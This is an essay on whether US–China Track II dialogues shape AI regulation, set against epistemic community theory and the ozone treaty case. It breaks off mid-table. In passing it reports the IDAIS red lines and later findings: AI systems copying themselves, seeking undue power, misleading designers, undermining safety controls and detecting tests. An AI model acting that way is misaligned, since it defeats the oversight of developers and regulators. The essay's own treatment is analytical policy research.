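# Can Track II Dialogue Change State Policy on AI Regulation? Expert Communities, Shared Understandings and Strategic Rivalry

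## Track II dialogue and the claim made for it

Track II dialogue is unofficial discussion between experts and former officials of different states who do not speak for their governments. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term in the early 1980s for a practice that already existed under other names. Since 2019, several American and Chinese institutions have used it to discuss artificial intelligence (AI), a technology in which their two countries lead the world and compete hard. Some of the people involved believe that the meetings, besides keeping the rivals talking, change how their governments regulate AI, because experts from both countries come to understand its dangers in the same way and take that understanding home. Whether the meetings have this effect depends a good deal on what counts as Track II and what counts as a change of policy.

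### Track I, Track 1.5 and Track II

The tracks differ in who takes part and in what capacity. Track I means official talks between governments. On 20 September 2026, for example, the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led trade talks in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two teams also discussed AI.

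Track 1.5 dialogue mixes serving officials with non-officials. Under the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) definition, the officials attend in an unofficial capacity, and they can go beyond their governments' talking points. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reported one such meeting in Beijing on 25 August 2026. The Asia Society, an American non-profit, and the Chinese Communist Party's International Department hosted it. About 40 people, including Chinese officials, scholars and American business figures, discussed AI cooperation, trade and political trust.

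Track II dialogues include no serving officials. The longest-running one devoted to AI is between the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing. It covers AI and national security.

In practice, the same meeting can be Track II for one delegation and closer to Track 1.5 for the other. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, a handbook for organisers, expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government connections on average than their American counterparts. This may limit what the Chinese participants can say, and it affects how others hear them.

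### The working rules

Peter Jones, in Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015), describes the usual format as a small, informal workshop, often chaired by an impartial third party. Participants step back from their governments' current positions rather than debating them, look for the causes of the dispute and try to work out options together. This usually takes a series of meetings.

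To protect this kind of talk, Guest and colleagues recommend the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they learn but may not reveal who said it. They are less sure about keeping attendees' names secret. Anonymity lowers the political risk of attending, but it also denies participants the credit they might gain from being seen to work on safety.

Track II dialogue gives governments deniability. R. David Edelman, a former US official who has spent seven years in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the participants explore ideas, not policies, and that governments have "total deniability in the outcomes". They can adopt some of the ideas or walk away. The same arrangement prevents the experts from promising anything on a government's behalf.

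Participants in Track II dialogue do not have to reach a public agreement, though some groups publish one. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy who joined several AI dialogues in China in the summer of 2026, said in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* that people speak more candidly when they do not feel they have to reach a consensus that would become public.

Think tanks, universities and non-profits organise the meetings. Former senior officials are valued participants because serving officials will listen to them. This creates what practitioners call the autonomy dilemma, to which Jones sees no easy solution. Well-connected people can carry an idea into government but tend to think as the government does, while independent people may have fresher ideas but nobody in office who trusts them.

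Most funding for Track II dialogue has traditionally come from large foundations and some governments, including the US government. A funder with known political leanings can discredit a dialogue. Guest and colleagues cite the Pugwash Conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear arms. The conferences seem to have lost credibility in the United States because much of their funding came from Cyrus Eaton, whom critics thought biased towards communism.

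### The main dialogues on AI

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI in military and other national security systems began in Beijing in October 2019. Its Chinese host is Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) describes the first three meetings, held in Beijing, in Munich and, during the pandemic, by video call. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired US Marine general, helped to lead those meetings. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, later headed the American side. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, two private philanthropies, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, funded the talks, and the teams met regularly in neutral countries. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development,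 Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together more scientists than security experts to discuss extreme risks from the most advanced AI systems. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua convened the first meeting in October 2023. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), the organisers' announcement, states that the purpose was to "build a shared understanding of risks" and to inform talks between governments. The scientists issue public statements. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, now runs the series. Fynn Heide, one of the non-profit's two founders, co-wrote the organisers' handbook, so at least one of the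 handbook's writers has a stake in the method. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* grant page lists $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026.

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a New York non-profit, has run exchanges between the two countries since the table-tennis visits of 1972. Its Track II on the digital economy started in March 2019 and covers AI, semiconductors and data. Dennis Blair, a former US director of national intelligence, leads the American team, and Xu Lin, a former official of China's state planning agency, leads the Chinese team. Company representatives also attend. After each round, the two sides write a consensus agreement with recommendations, which the Committee and its Chinese partner pass to the relevant offices in both governments. At the eighth round, in Beijing in October 2025, the participants suggested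 that AI might deserve its own dialogue. The Committee also convenes a separate Track II on strategic security, in which former officials discuss how to prevent crises in the Indo-Pacific.

Other groups meet more quietly. In May 2024, during the first official US–China talks on AI in Geneva, a Track II dialogue on military AI met in Thailand. DefenseScoop interviewed two of the Americans beforehand, one anonymously, for *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, and agreed not to publish until the meeting was over.

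### Why governments allow it

Governments have not always liked private citizens discussing national security with a rival. George Shultz, US Secretary of State under Ronald Reagan, feared that such talks would confuse foreigners about the US position. Jones quotes him recalling that he more than once had his officials tell a foreign government that the United States had nothing to do with a Track II initiative. After leaving office, Shultz came to view Track II more favorably.

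In return, officials get both labour and information. Edelman points out that people in government have no time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies and rely on outsiders for them. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in such talks for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, described them to KPBS as a road map of how the other side might react in different scenarios. The anonymous American who went to Thailand assumed that someone at every meeting was there to gather intelligence on the US team, and did not mind, because a report through Chinese intelligence channels would deliver the message faster.

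Track II can also keep a conversation going when official talks have stopped. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) calls official engagement on digital questions inadequate and describes Track II as often "the only functioning venue for substantive exchange". The participants were assessing their own work, but serving officials have used Track II in this way. China cut off military talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran, at the time the top China official on the National Security Council, says she and her colleagues floated ideas in Track II meetings about the level and topics of renewed talks, then negotiated through formal channels. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to resume military talks in November 2023.

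Official interest varies over time. Some participants told KPBS in September 2026 that the Trump administration had engaged less with the dialogues than its predecessors had, and that this made the work harder.

### Four grades of policy shift

A policy shift here means a change in a government's position that would not have happened, or not when it did, without the influence in question. These changes vary greatly in importance, so it helps to grade them.

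The lightest grade is opening talks, in which two governments agree that their officials will discuss AI, as Biden and Xi did in November 2023. In a joint declaration, both governments publicly commit to the same principle, as the two presidents did a year later when they agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. A working mechanism is an arrangement that officials operate from day to day. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, and the channel will count as a working mechanism once officials on both sides use it. The heaviest grade is a binding rule, which requires a state, or the companies under its law, to do something or refrain from it, with a penalty or some other consequence for breach. Examples would be a law requiring a licence for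 the largest AI training runs, or a treaty limit that both sides could check.

Agreeing to talk requires much less of governments than regulating AI does. PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* reported that at the Geneva meeting of May 2024, American officials complained of China's misuse of AI and Chinese officials complained of American restrictions. Neither government had to change anything it was doing in order to attend. Two leaders can also open talks on their own authority, whereas a rule on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) applies to private companies and needs legislation or an agency with regulatory powers. It probably also needs some way of knowing whether the rival complies. Edelman makes a related point when he contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, noting that no state has a monopoly on AI.

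A government may want talks precisely because they carry no binding obligations. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) describes a Brookings event in October 2026 at which Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace recommended technical exchanges because they could improve safety without immediately requiring binding restraints on both sides. When asked whether arms control was a suitable framework at this stage, James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, replied, "The short answer is no," citing the two countries' different perceptions of the risks and a lack of the necessary data.

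Still, talks may lead to more demanding commitments. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure its adversaries about powerful AI, treats diplomacy, including Track II, as a way to build the forums and relationships that governments can later use to negotiate them.

### The claim as four premises

Three people credit Track II dialogues they took part in with different kinds of influence over AI policy. The anonymous participant in the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have been among the results of the 2023 summit without Track II, which is a claim about opening talks. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who was also in Thailand, says that only years of quiet dialogue made the 2024 joint statement on nuclear weapons possible. Ya-Qin Zhang makes the strongest claim, saying in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety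 Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* that many governments, including China's, have drawn on the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in formulating "their relevant policies and regulations".

Guest and colleagues supply the general theory. They expect safety dialogues to help participants converge on what their institutions and countries should do and to encourage those bodies to do it, and they note that international networks of experts, which political scientists call epistemic communities, seem to have helped with nuclear arms control. Taken apart, the argument has four premises:

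1. Experts in rival states can reach a common understanding of AI's risks and remedies.
2. That understanding reaches the people who decide policy.
3. It changes what those people want, and does not only serve what they wanted already.
4. The change survives rivalry between the states and politics within them.

The claim needs all four premises. How much each requires depends on the degree of policy shift. A shared vocabulary might be enough to open talks, while a binding rule would also require experts to agree on remedies. The third premise is the easiest to overlook, because the record of meetings can look much the same whether a government picked up an idea from Track II or planted it there. In Beran's account of the military talks, officials already wanted the channel reopened and used Track II to work out how. The third premise holds only if the experts gave officials a new aim or a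 reason to give up an existing one. The fourth concerns time, since presidents change, trade disputes flare up, and a new administration may see its predecessor's commitment, made on expert advice, as a concession to a competitor.

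## What an epistemic community is and why governments might listen to it

The case for Track II dialogue draws on a theory that predates any dialogue on AI. In 1992 the journal *International Organization* published a special issue on how knowledge affects cooperation between states. In its opening article, *Introduction*, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and "an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge" within it. Members may come from several professions and need not be natural scientists. They also do not have to meet formally or live in different countries, although Haas expects a transnational network to have a more lasting influence than a national one.

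### The four criteria

Haas defines membership by what people believe, and lists four things that members must have in common.

Members of an epistemic community share principled beliefs, meaning values that give them a reason to act. Two toxicologists can agree on how many cancers a pesticide causes and still disagree about whether a government should accept that number in return for cheaper food. They would share principled beliefs only if they also agreed on what the government should accept.

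Members of an epistemic community share causal beliefs about what produces a problem, and therefore about which policies would affect it. For much of the nineteenth century, scientists could not agree whether a microbe or foul vapours caused cholera. Mai'a Cross recounts in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (2013) that when they reached a consensus in the late 1890s, governments could adopt international sanitary guidelines for the first time.

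Members also share notions of validity, the tests a claim must pass before they rely on it. Haas mentions a Catholic priest, trained in carbon dating, who offered evidence against the claim that the Turin shroud was Christ's. The priest applied the test that other carbon-dating specialists trust, even though many in his church revered the cloth.

The last criterion is a common policy enterprise, a practical aim to which members apply their expertise because they think it will make people better off. Cross cites the specialists who wanted governments to free up trade in services. When they began, governments did not talk about services as a kind of trade, but the specialists persuaded them to bring services into the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade.

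None of this requires the experts to be right. Haas treats knowledge as accepted belief and expects a consensus to change as research goes on. Experts can also form rival communities. Claire Dunlop's research review *Epistemic Communities* (2011) describes a study of health policy in South Africa, where a "counter-epistemic community" explained AIDS in a fundamentally different way from the established one and recommended radically different policies.

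### From uncertainty to influence

According to Haas, governments listen to experts when officials do not understand a problem well enough to know where their own country's interest lies. The experts explain how the problem works and what would probably follow from each course of action. Some of them then take posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and international secretariats, where they can build their view of the problem into these bodies' routines. Haas calls this last step institutionalisation, and it helps to explain why states sometimes go on cooperating after the balance of power that first made them do so has changed.

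Haas uses "uncertainty" narrowly, to mean ignorance of a physical or social process, its links to other processes and the likely consequences of acting on it, where working these out takes technical expertise. Two of his examples are how to avoid nuclear destruction and how to respond to a suspected threat to the ozone layer. He excludes guesses about other states' intentions, estimates of whether a particular event will happen, and doubts about whether a state can reach a goal on its own.

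Officials dealing with AI are uncertain in both ways. They don't know whether a rival government intends to keep an agreement, which is a question for diplomats and intelligence services and one on which computer scientists have no special authority. They also don't know whether a certain way of training a model could produce a system that deceives its testers, which computer scientists can study. Haas's theory gives a reason to expect experts to influence how officials understand training methods, but no particular reason to expect them to influence how officials judge a rival's good faith.

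Once officials have asked for help, experts can affect a decision without making it. They can say who would gain and who would lose from a policy, or show that solving one problem will make another worse. They also narrow the options by persuading officials that several are unworkable. This does much to determine the result because, as Haas notes, drawing on the economist Herbert Simon, organisations rarely compare every possible policy and tend to settle for one that is good enough.

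Officials may also consult experts because they want support for a policy they have already chosen, grounds for waiting, or somebody to blame if things go wrong. Haas notes that the contributors to the special issue drew on two traditions. Organisation theory suggests that officials who lack information will look for credible technical advice and defer to it. Much of the literature on politics suggests that leaders defer only to advice that serves ends they already have. The third premise of the claim for Track II, that experts change what governments want, depends on organisation theory being right at least some of the time.

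Haas thinks experts can change a government's aims even when leaders consult them for political reasons. Leaders who do not understand a problem may not know which course would serve them politically, and the experts they call in sometimes move policy towards goals the leaders never had in mind. He also concedes that the distribution of power between states limits how far any of them will follow such experts. His argument shows that experts can have this influence, but whether they did has to be studied case by case.

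Haas and Cross disagree somewhat about when governments listen to experts. Haas holds that officials often look for new advice only after a crisis or a failed policy. Cross replies that international politics is normally uncertain, and that more uncertainty does not necessarily give experts more influence. In her view, experts who want officials to listen during a crisis may need to establish themselves beforehand. If she is right, a dialogue with no visible results for years may still be useful preparation, but this also makes it hard to tell when such a dialogue has failed.

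### Telling epistemic communities from other groups

Many groups with some expertise try to influence policy. Haas separates them mainly by whether their members share values and whether they share causal beliefs. The table shows his scheme and adds advocacy networks from Cross's discussion.

| Group | Shared values | Shared causal beliefs | What drives it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | Yes | Yes | A policy aim based on expert knowledge | Whale scientists advising on the management of whaling |
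| Academic discipline | No | Largely | Research and professional standards | Economists as a whole |
| Interest group | Yes | Not necessarily | Its members' interests | Managers in the whaling industry |
| Advocacy network | Yes | Not necessarily | A moral cause | "Free Tibet" activists |
| Bureaucratic coalition | No | No | Missions and budgets | Agencies allied to protect their funding |

A discipline is usually too broad to be an epistemic community. Economists have similar training but no agreed view of what governments should do, whereas a group of Keynesian economists working for particular policies could form one. An interest group may also employ experts and cite good research. But Haas expects members of an epistemic community, unlike an interest group, to withdraw from the policy debate if anomalies undermine their causal beliefs.

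That test helps in judging scientists who work for industry. According to Haas, corporate atmospheric scientists in the ozone dispute kept to their scientific beliefs even when these conflicted with their company's immediate economic needs. An industry salary therefore does not disqualify a scientist from belonging to an epistemic community. But the test works only when the evidence conflicts with the employer's interests. Until then, outsiders cannot tell a sincere company scientist from a compliant one. This is a serious difficulty in AI, because the companies that build the most capable systems employ many of the people who understand them best.

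It is harder to say whether scientists who campaign publicly belong to an epistemic community. *The role of expertise in governance processes* describes "advocacy scientists" who press for a specific course of action, typically with urgency and in public, and who tend to believe that science dictates policy. Campaigning is compatible with Haas's definition, since members of an epistemic community must want some policy. But their demands must rest on professional knowledge, and they must be willing to drop those demands if that knowledge proves wrong. Cross excludes the "Free Tibet" activists on this ground, because they act from a moral conviction that no finding would change. Scientists who have signed petitions and given interviews presumably find it more embarrassing to retract than those who have advised in private, so campaigning may weaken the willingness to change their minds that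 is supposed to set them apart from other activists.

A government's own technical staff can also belong to an epistemic community. Cross argues that a post inside government may even help, since it brings direct access to decisions. Cross also suggests that members of a community, unlike those of an ordinary committee, will often have known each other before, meet informally outside work, and produce results that go beyond their formal task. Dunlop cautions that officials sometimes assemble experts to justify a decision they have already made, or to take the politics out of an emotive one. Such experts may satisfy all four criteria without changing what the government wanted.

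### The ozone layer

Haas himself studied the best-known successful case. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) draws on more than 35 interviews he conducted in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, and on files from the US State Department and the United Nations Environment Programme.

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers put in spray cans, refrigerators and foam packaging. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California at Irvine, proposed that CFCs carry chlorine into the stratosphere, where it destroys the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. Their hypothesis attracted little public attention until September, when they presented it at a large conference of the American Chemical Society.

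Officials could not see for themselves what CFCs were doing to the ozone layer, which is invisible and lies seven to fifteen miles up. At least 192 chemical reactions and 48 processes driven by light take place in the stratosphere, and most computer models included about 150 of these or fewer. Researchers used the models to project ozone levels a hundred years ahead, and the results depended heavily on their assumptions. If CFC emissions grew by 2.5 per cent a year instead of 1.2 per cent, the projected effects on public health were 90 per cent greater. This is the kind of uncertainty Haas has in mind, because officials who wanted to know what CFCs would do had to rely on people who could build and judge such models.

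The scientists pressed their case before anyone had confirmed it, arguing that if the United States waited for proof, the damage in the meantime might be irreversible. Dunlop, in *Epistemic Communities: A Reply to Toke* (2000), stresses that they could do this because they agreed firmly among themselves. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs as a propellant in spray cans. In May 1985, Joseph Farman of the British Antarctic Survey and two colleagues reported large losses of ozone over Antarctica, which came as a shock.

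Some members of the community held official posts. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart based on Haas's account, lists Rowland, Molina and Farman alongside Robert Watson of NASA and two senior State Department officials, John Negroponte and Richard Benedick. In November 1986 the State Department set out principles for an international agreement, and Benedick became the agreement's best-known American advocate.

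Haas concludes that the experts affected the timing and strictness of the rules, partly by persuading individuals and partly by taking over decision-making channels. He gives most weight to their influence on the United States and on DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs. Once those two had changed their positions, other governments and companies faced different circumstances when making their own decisions.

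Procedure helped shape the European Community's position. A small committee of the past, present and future chairs of its environment ministers drew up the initial positions. When Britain, which resisted strict controls, was not among the three, the small committee could support tougher controls, although Britain could still block them in the full committee. In 1987 the UN Environment Programme brought modellers together to compare how various controls would affect the ozone layer. That September, governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs, and 93 countries agreed in June 1990 to ban ozone-destroying chemicals.

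The experts had several advantages. They studied a natural system that they could measure, and Cross's summary of the research lists natural systems and respected quantitative data among the conditions that make experts persuasive. They had access to decision-makers, and some were decision-makers themselves. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, points out that ozone depletion lent itself to a technological solution more than many other environmental problems did. People could keep using refrigeration with a different gas. No country's military strength depended on CFCs.

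Some of these conditions also provide rival explanations. Falkner argues that the technological solution put companies at the centre of events, so the experts may have succeeded because industry could adapt. American pressure also mattered. When Senator John Chafee asked at a congressional hearing in May 1987 whether his ozone bills had helped in the negotiations for a strong treaty, Benedick said they had. India Environment Portal's *Science backs the politically correct* reports that Karen Litfin, in her book on the case, finds the epistemic community approach only partly adequate and gives the critical role to a contest between branches of knowledge. Dunlop quotes Litfin's further objection that scientific information can simply rationalise existing conflicts.

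Roger Pielke goes further in *More Problems With the FJC Science Manual for Federal Judges*, rejecting the familiar story that a scientific consensus motivated action on ozone. The dates give this some support. In October 1987, a month after governments had agreed the treaty, the Harvard scientist Michael McElroy told Congress that there was "no longer reason to doubt" the main role of industrial gases in the Antarctic losses. Haas's account is consistent with this timing, because it requires agreement only within a small network of experts, not across atmospheric science. But the timing does mean that the experts' influence came from something other than proof.

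Haas makes a good case that the experts made controls earlier and stricter. It is less clear that they could have done so without American pressure and a technical alternative for the manufacturers.

### Cross's revision

Twenty years later, Cross thought researchers had applied the idea too narrowly, mostly to scientists and economists in single case studies. She argues that diplomats, judges, bankers and military officers can have just as strong a claim to expert knowledge. In her account, professionalism holds a community together, whether or not the profession is scientific. This matters for Track II dialogue on AI, in which retired generals and former diplomats sit beside computer scientists.

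Cross also treats communities as stronger or weaker, where earlier writers had tended to ask only whether one existed. Her main hypothesis is that a more cohesive community will have more influence. She proposes four measures of cohesion:

- how rigorously the profession selects and trains its members
- how often they meet, and how well
- whether they share professional norms about how to argue and reach agreement
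- whether they have a common culture, in the sense of identifying with one another

She believes that small informal meetings strengthen cohesion most, which supports the format Track II organisers already use. Members who disagree on substance can still compromise if they trust how their colleagues work.

Her best examples come from the European Union. Member states' ambassadors in Brussels receive instructions from their governments, but she finds that they would rather persuade one another than bargain hard, and that they try to convince their governments of the benefits of common action. Senior officers on the EU's military committee sometimes stay away from a meeting and send their deputies to read out their government's position when it is rigid and would break an existing consensus.

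These are officials of allied countries that had already committed to working together, and many of them see each other constantly. The Brookings–Tsinghua group has met only about twice a year, and its members come from rival powers. Cross's evidence suggests that cohesion can soften national positions among partners, but it does not show whether the same happens between competitors.

Ronald Krebs, a critic whom Cross discusses, suspects that experts may reflect their country's culture and strategic interests more than their profession. Dunlop's review cites some evidence for this from a survey of nuclear scientists in the United States and the European Union, whose political values and national context affected the policies they preferred. If nationality matters among nuclear scientists in friendly countries, it probably matters at least as much among American and Chinese specialists in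 military AI.

### The danger of reasoning in a circle

The main objection to the concept is that researchers may select cases by their outcome. After governments sign a treaty, a researcher can nearly always find experts who wanted it, call them an epistemic community, and cite them as the reason for the treaty. But if the researcher identified the community because the treaty was signed, the community cannot explain the treaty.

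In her review, Dunlop found 638 works that cited Haas's article, but few identified a community by the four beliefs that define it. Most used the term loosely for any group of experts who give advice. She also describes Haas's own cases as extreme examples, which show the most influence experts can have but give little evidence of what they usually achieve.

Researchers can avoid this problem by identifying the community's members and their beliefs before looking at the outcome. Haas recommends finding members among the experts whose names recur on delegation lists, or who draft background reports and brief diplomats. Their early publications, testimony and speeches show what they believed at the time. The researcher then traces what they did, looks for other possible outcomes, and considers whether something else could explain the decision. Haas also recommends comparing countries where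 the community was active with countries where it was not, and comparing the periods before, during and after its activity.

Failures are as useful to study as successes, because a theory that predicts influence for cohesive, well-connected experts on technical questions must also explain cases where such experts had none. Cross suggests that the qualities that make a community strong could also help researchers identify unsuccessful ones. Löblová (2018), in *Epistemic communities and experts in health policy-making*, notes that public health specialists tend to blame poor communication when governments ignore them, while political science has other explanations for why the policies experts prefer succeed or fail.

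The ozone case meets this standard fairly well. Rowland and Molina published their causal belief 13 years before the Montreal Protocol, so Haas did not attribute it to them in hindsight. His list of members is less reliable, because he carried out his interviews between 1988 and 1990, after the outcome was known, and included officials who helped write the American position. Counting those officials as members makes the community look more influential, because it credits the community with some work they did as part of their jobs.

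Researchers can apply the method to AI with less hindsight because the International Dialogues on AI Safety publish dated statements, so the participants' recommendations can be compared with what governments later did.

### Three depths of common understanding

Haas's criteria are demanding, and experts who get on well may meet only some of them. It therefore helps to distinguish between degrees of shared understanding.

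At the shallowest level, experts share a vocabulary. Doctors who blamed a microbe for cholera and doctors who blamed foul air were talking about the same disease, but governments couldn't learn how to stop it from that agreement alone. Similarly, American and Chinese experts could agree on what to call an "AI incident" while disagreeing about why incidents happen. A shared vocabulary prevents misunderstandings and makes it easier to exchange information, but it satisfies none of Haas's four criteria.

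Experts who share causal beliefs agree on what produces a problem and on what counts as evidence for it. Access to the same data does not guarantee this agreement. In the disputes over livestock growth hormones that Dunlop studied, an epistemic community in Europe and another in the United States interpreted the same scientific evidence in contrasting ways, and their interpretations served to justify different policies.

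Experts may agree on the causes of a problem and still leave open what to do about it. Haas cites studies of pesticides in which states reacted differently to the same expert consensus. He also describes negotiations over international commodity arrangements in which new knowledge convinced the participants that cooperation would not bring joint gains, and the attempt to coordinate policy collapsed. AI experts could likewise agree that a proposed limit would be impossible to verify, and their agreement would count against a treaty.

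Sharing remedies takes agreement on particular measures, in enough detail for governments to carry them out. In the ozone negotiations, the United States wanted limits on the consumption of CFCs, and had to say what consumption meant. Its formula was

consumption = production − exports + imports − amounts destroyed.

Each term affects what countries can do. Without the term for imports, a country could close its own factories, buy the same quantity of CFCs abroad and report zero consumption. Experts who have reached this level have usually had to settle questions of value as well, such as how much risk is acceptable and who should bear the cost of reducing it. They form an epistemic community in Haas's full sense only once they have settled those questions. A Track II group that has agreed on definitions may be useful to both governments even if it is far from that point.

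## Whether AI experts in rival countries share an understanding

US and Chinese experts meet in two quite different groups. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together scientists, who sign joint statements, while the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue brings together security specialists, who have written glossaries. Fu Ying has taken part in both, but agreement among the scientists is still weak evidence of what the security specialists think, so each group needs its own assessment.

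### What the scientists have signed

After a first meeting near Oxford in 2023, which produced a general call for coordinated action, the scientists met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 and became much more specific. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they proposed five "red lines" to rule out any AI system that:

- can copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
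- acts to increase its power and influence unduly
- substantially helps anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violates the conventions on biological and chemical weapons
- can carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines

The scientists trace the danger to misuse by people and to loss of human control, and warn that both could grow greatly as AI approaches human intelligence. They propose that governments register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, and that developers be required to show that their systems will not cross a red line. They would make access to global markets depend on an international audit of each country's rules. They also want developers and government funders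 to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

The organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists 25 signatories from the Beijing meeting. Thirteen were from China, including the chief executive of the AI company Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance. Only three worked at American universities, and none came from a leading American AI company. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who attended, found "remarkable agreement", according to Silicon UK. This agreement was more between Chinese and Western scientists than between Chinese and American ones, although Sam Bowman of the American company Anthropic signed the next statement.

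The Beijing signatories agreed on the causes but only outlined their remedies. A government that wanted to enforce the red lines would have to decide when an increase in power is "undue" and how much computing power should trigger registration. The scientists recognised this and called for methods of applying the lines before any system came close to crossing them.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued in Venice in September 2024, proposed that developers show their own country's authorities that their systems will not cross lines such as those drawn in Beijing. An international body could later set standards and use verification methods to enforce them. In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists addressed deception by AI systems, which they had treated in Beijing sixteen months earlier as a danger to prevent. They wrote that some systems "already demonstrate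 the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts".

The most recent statement dates from April 2026, when the four scientists who had convened the first dialogue met others at the Royal Society in London. *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), gives the English text and the official Chinese translation. The participants forecast that within a year, attackers with very limited resources and no government backing would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. The statement mentions loss of control over AI only near the end, as a later danger.

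Their recommendations were fairly concrete:

- Leading AI countries should each build the capacity to test frontier models for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities.
- Governments and developers should set thresholds above which a model needs testing before release, and possibly a delay, and should write these into a legal compact.
- Developers should restrict the most dangerous biological capabilities to vetted users, such as researchers at approved institutions.
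- Governments should coordinate on mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA.

These proposals come closest to shared remedies, although the thresholds still have no numbers. They are also easier for rivals to accept than the Beijing proposals, because both governments oppose terrorists and criminals, and neither has to admit the other's inspectors if each country tests its own models. But their scope is narrower, since a statement about non-state actors excludes cyberattacks by governments, which Washington and Beijing regularly accuse each other of.

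### A wider agreement about research

A larger group has agreed on what scientists should study. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a meeting on 26 April 2025 with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. A second meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Its contributors, who wrote in a personal capacity, include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as well as Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. Several were civil servants, which makes the exercise closer to Track 1.5 than Track II, but nobody from a US government agency is on the list.

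The 2025 participants divided research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. In 2026 they added a fourth area, society's resilience to failures and misuse, because incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight.

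The experts agree about causes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* reports agreement, for example, that some models can detect when they are being tested, that this makes some test results less trustworthy, and that safeguards are relatively easy to remove from models whose parameters anyone can download. But it describes itself as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document", and leaves policy research out of its scope. It argues that rivals would lose little by sharing much of this knowledge, just as Boeing and Airbus share information on aviation safety.

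The drafting method makes the agreement look somewhat stronger than it is. The organisers combined existing research agendas into a draft, circulated it and revised it after several rounds of comments, aiming to capture points of broad consensus. In 2025 they also tried to include the topics that participants suggested. A list of research topics can satisfy almost everyone if it includes each contributor's concern, so it is a weaker test of agreement than a choice between two policies would be.

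### Two glossaries of AI terms

The Brookings–Tsinghua group had the more modest aim of learning precisely what each side meant by a term, without having to settle on one meaning. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) contains only the American experts' definitions, and the Chinese experts published their own. The American definitions draw on official publications where the experts thought it appropriate, but neither government has endorsed them.

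The first American version, from August 2024, mostly covered weapons and military command. The group then moved on to risk. According to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, the two sides proposed 20 risk-related terms in Munich in February 2025 and each defined nine of them. In January 2026 each side published another entry, apparently both on "loss of control".

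The American experts define loss of control as a situation in which people cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for instance because it deceives them or copies itself. Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, wrote the Chinese entry in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). Li found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI and put together one in which a system is out of control if it does not operate according to the goals people intended, or if people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. Drawing on China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, Li also includes loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, meaning that extremists use AI to learn how to make them.

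Applied to particular cases, the two definitions give different answers:

| Situation | Loss of control for the American experts? | Loss of control for Li? |
|---|---|---|
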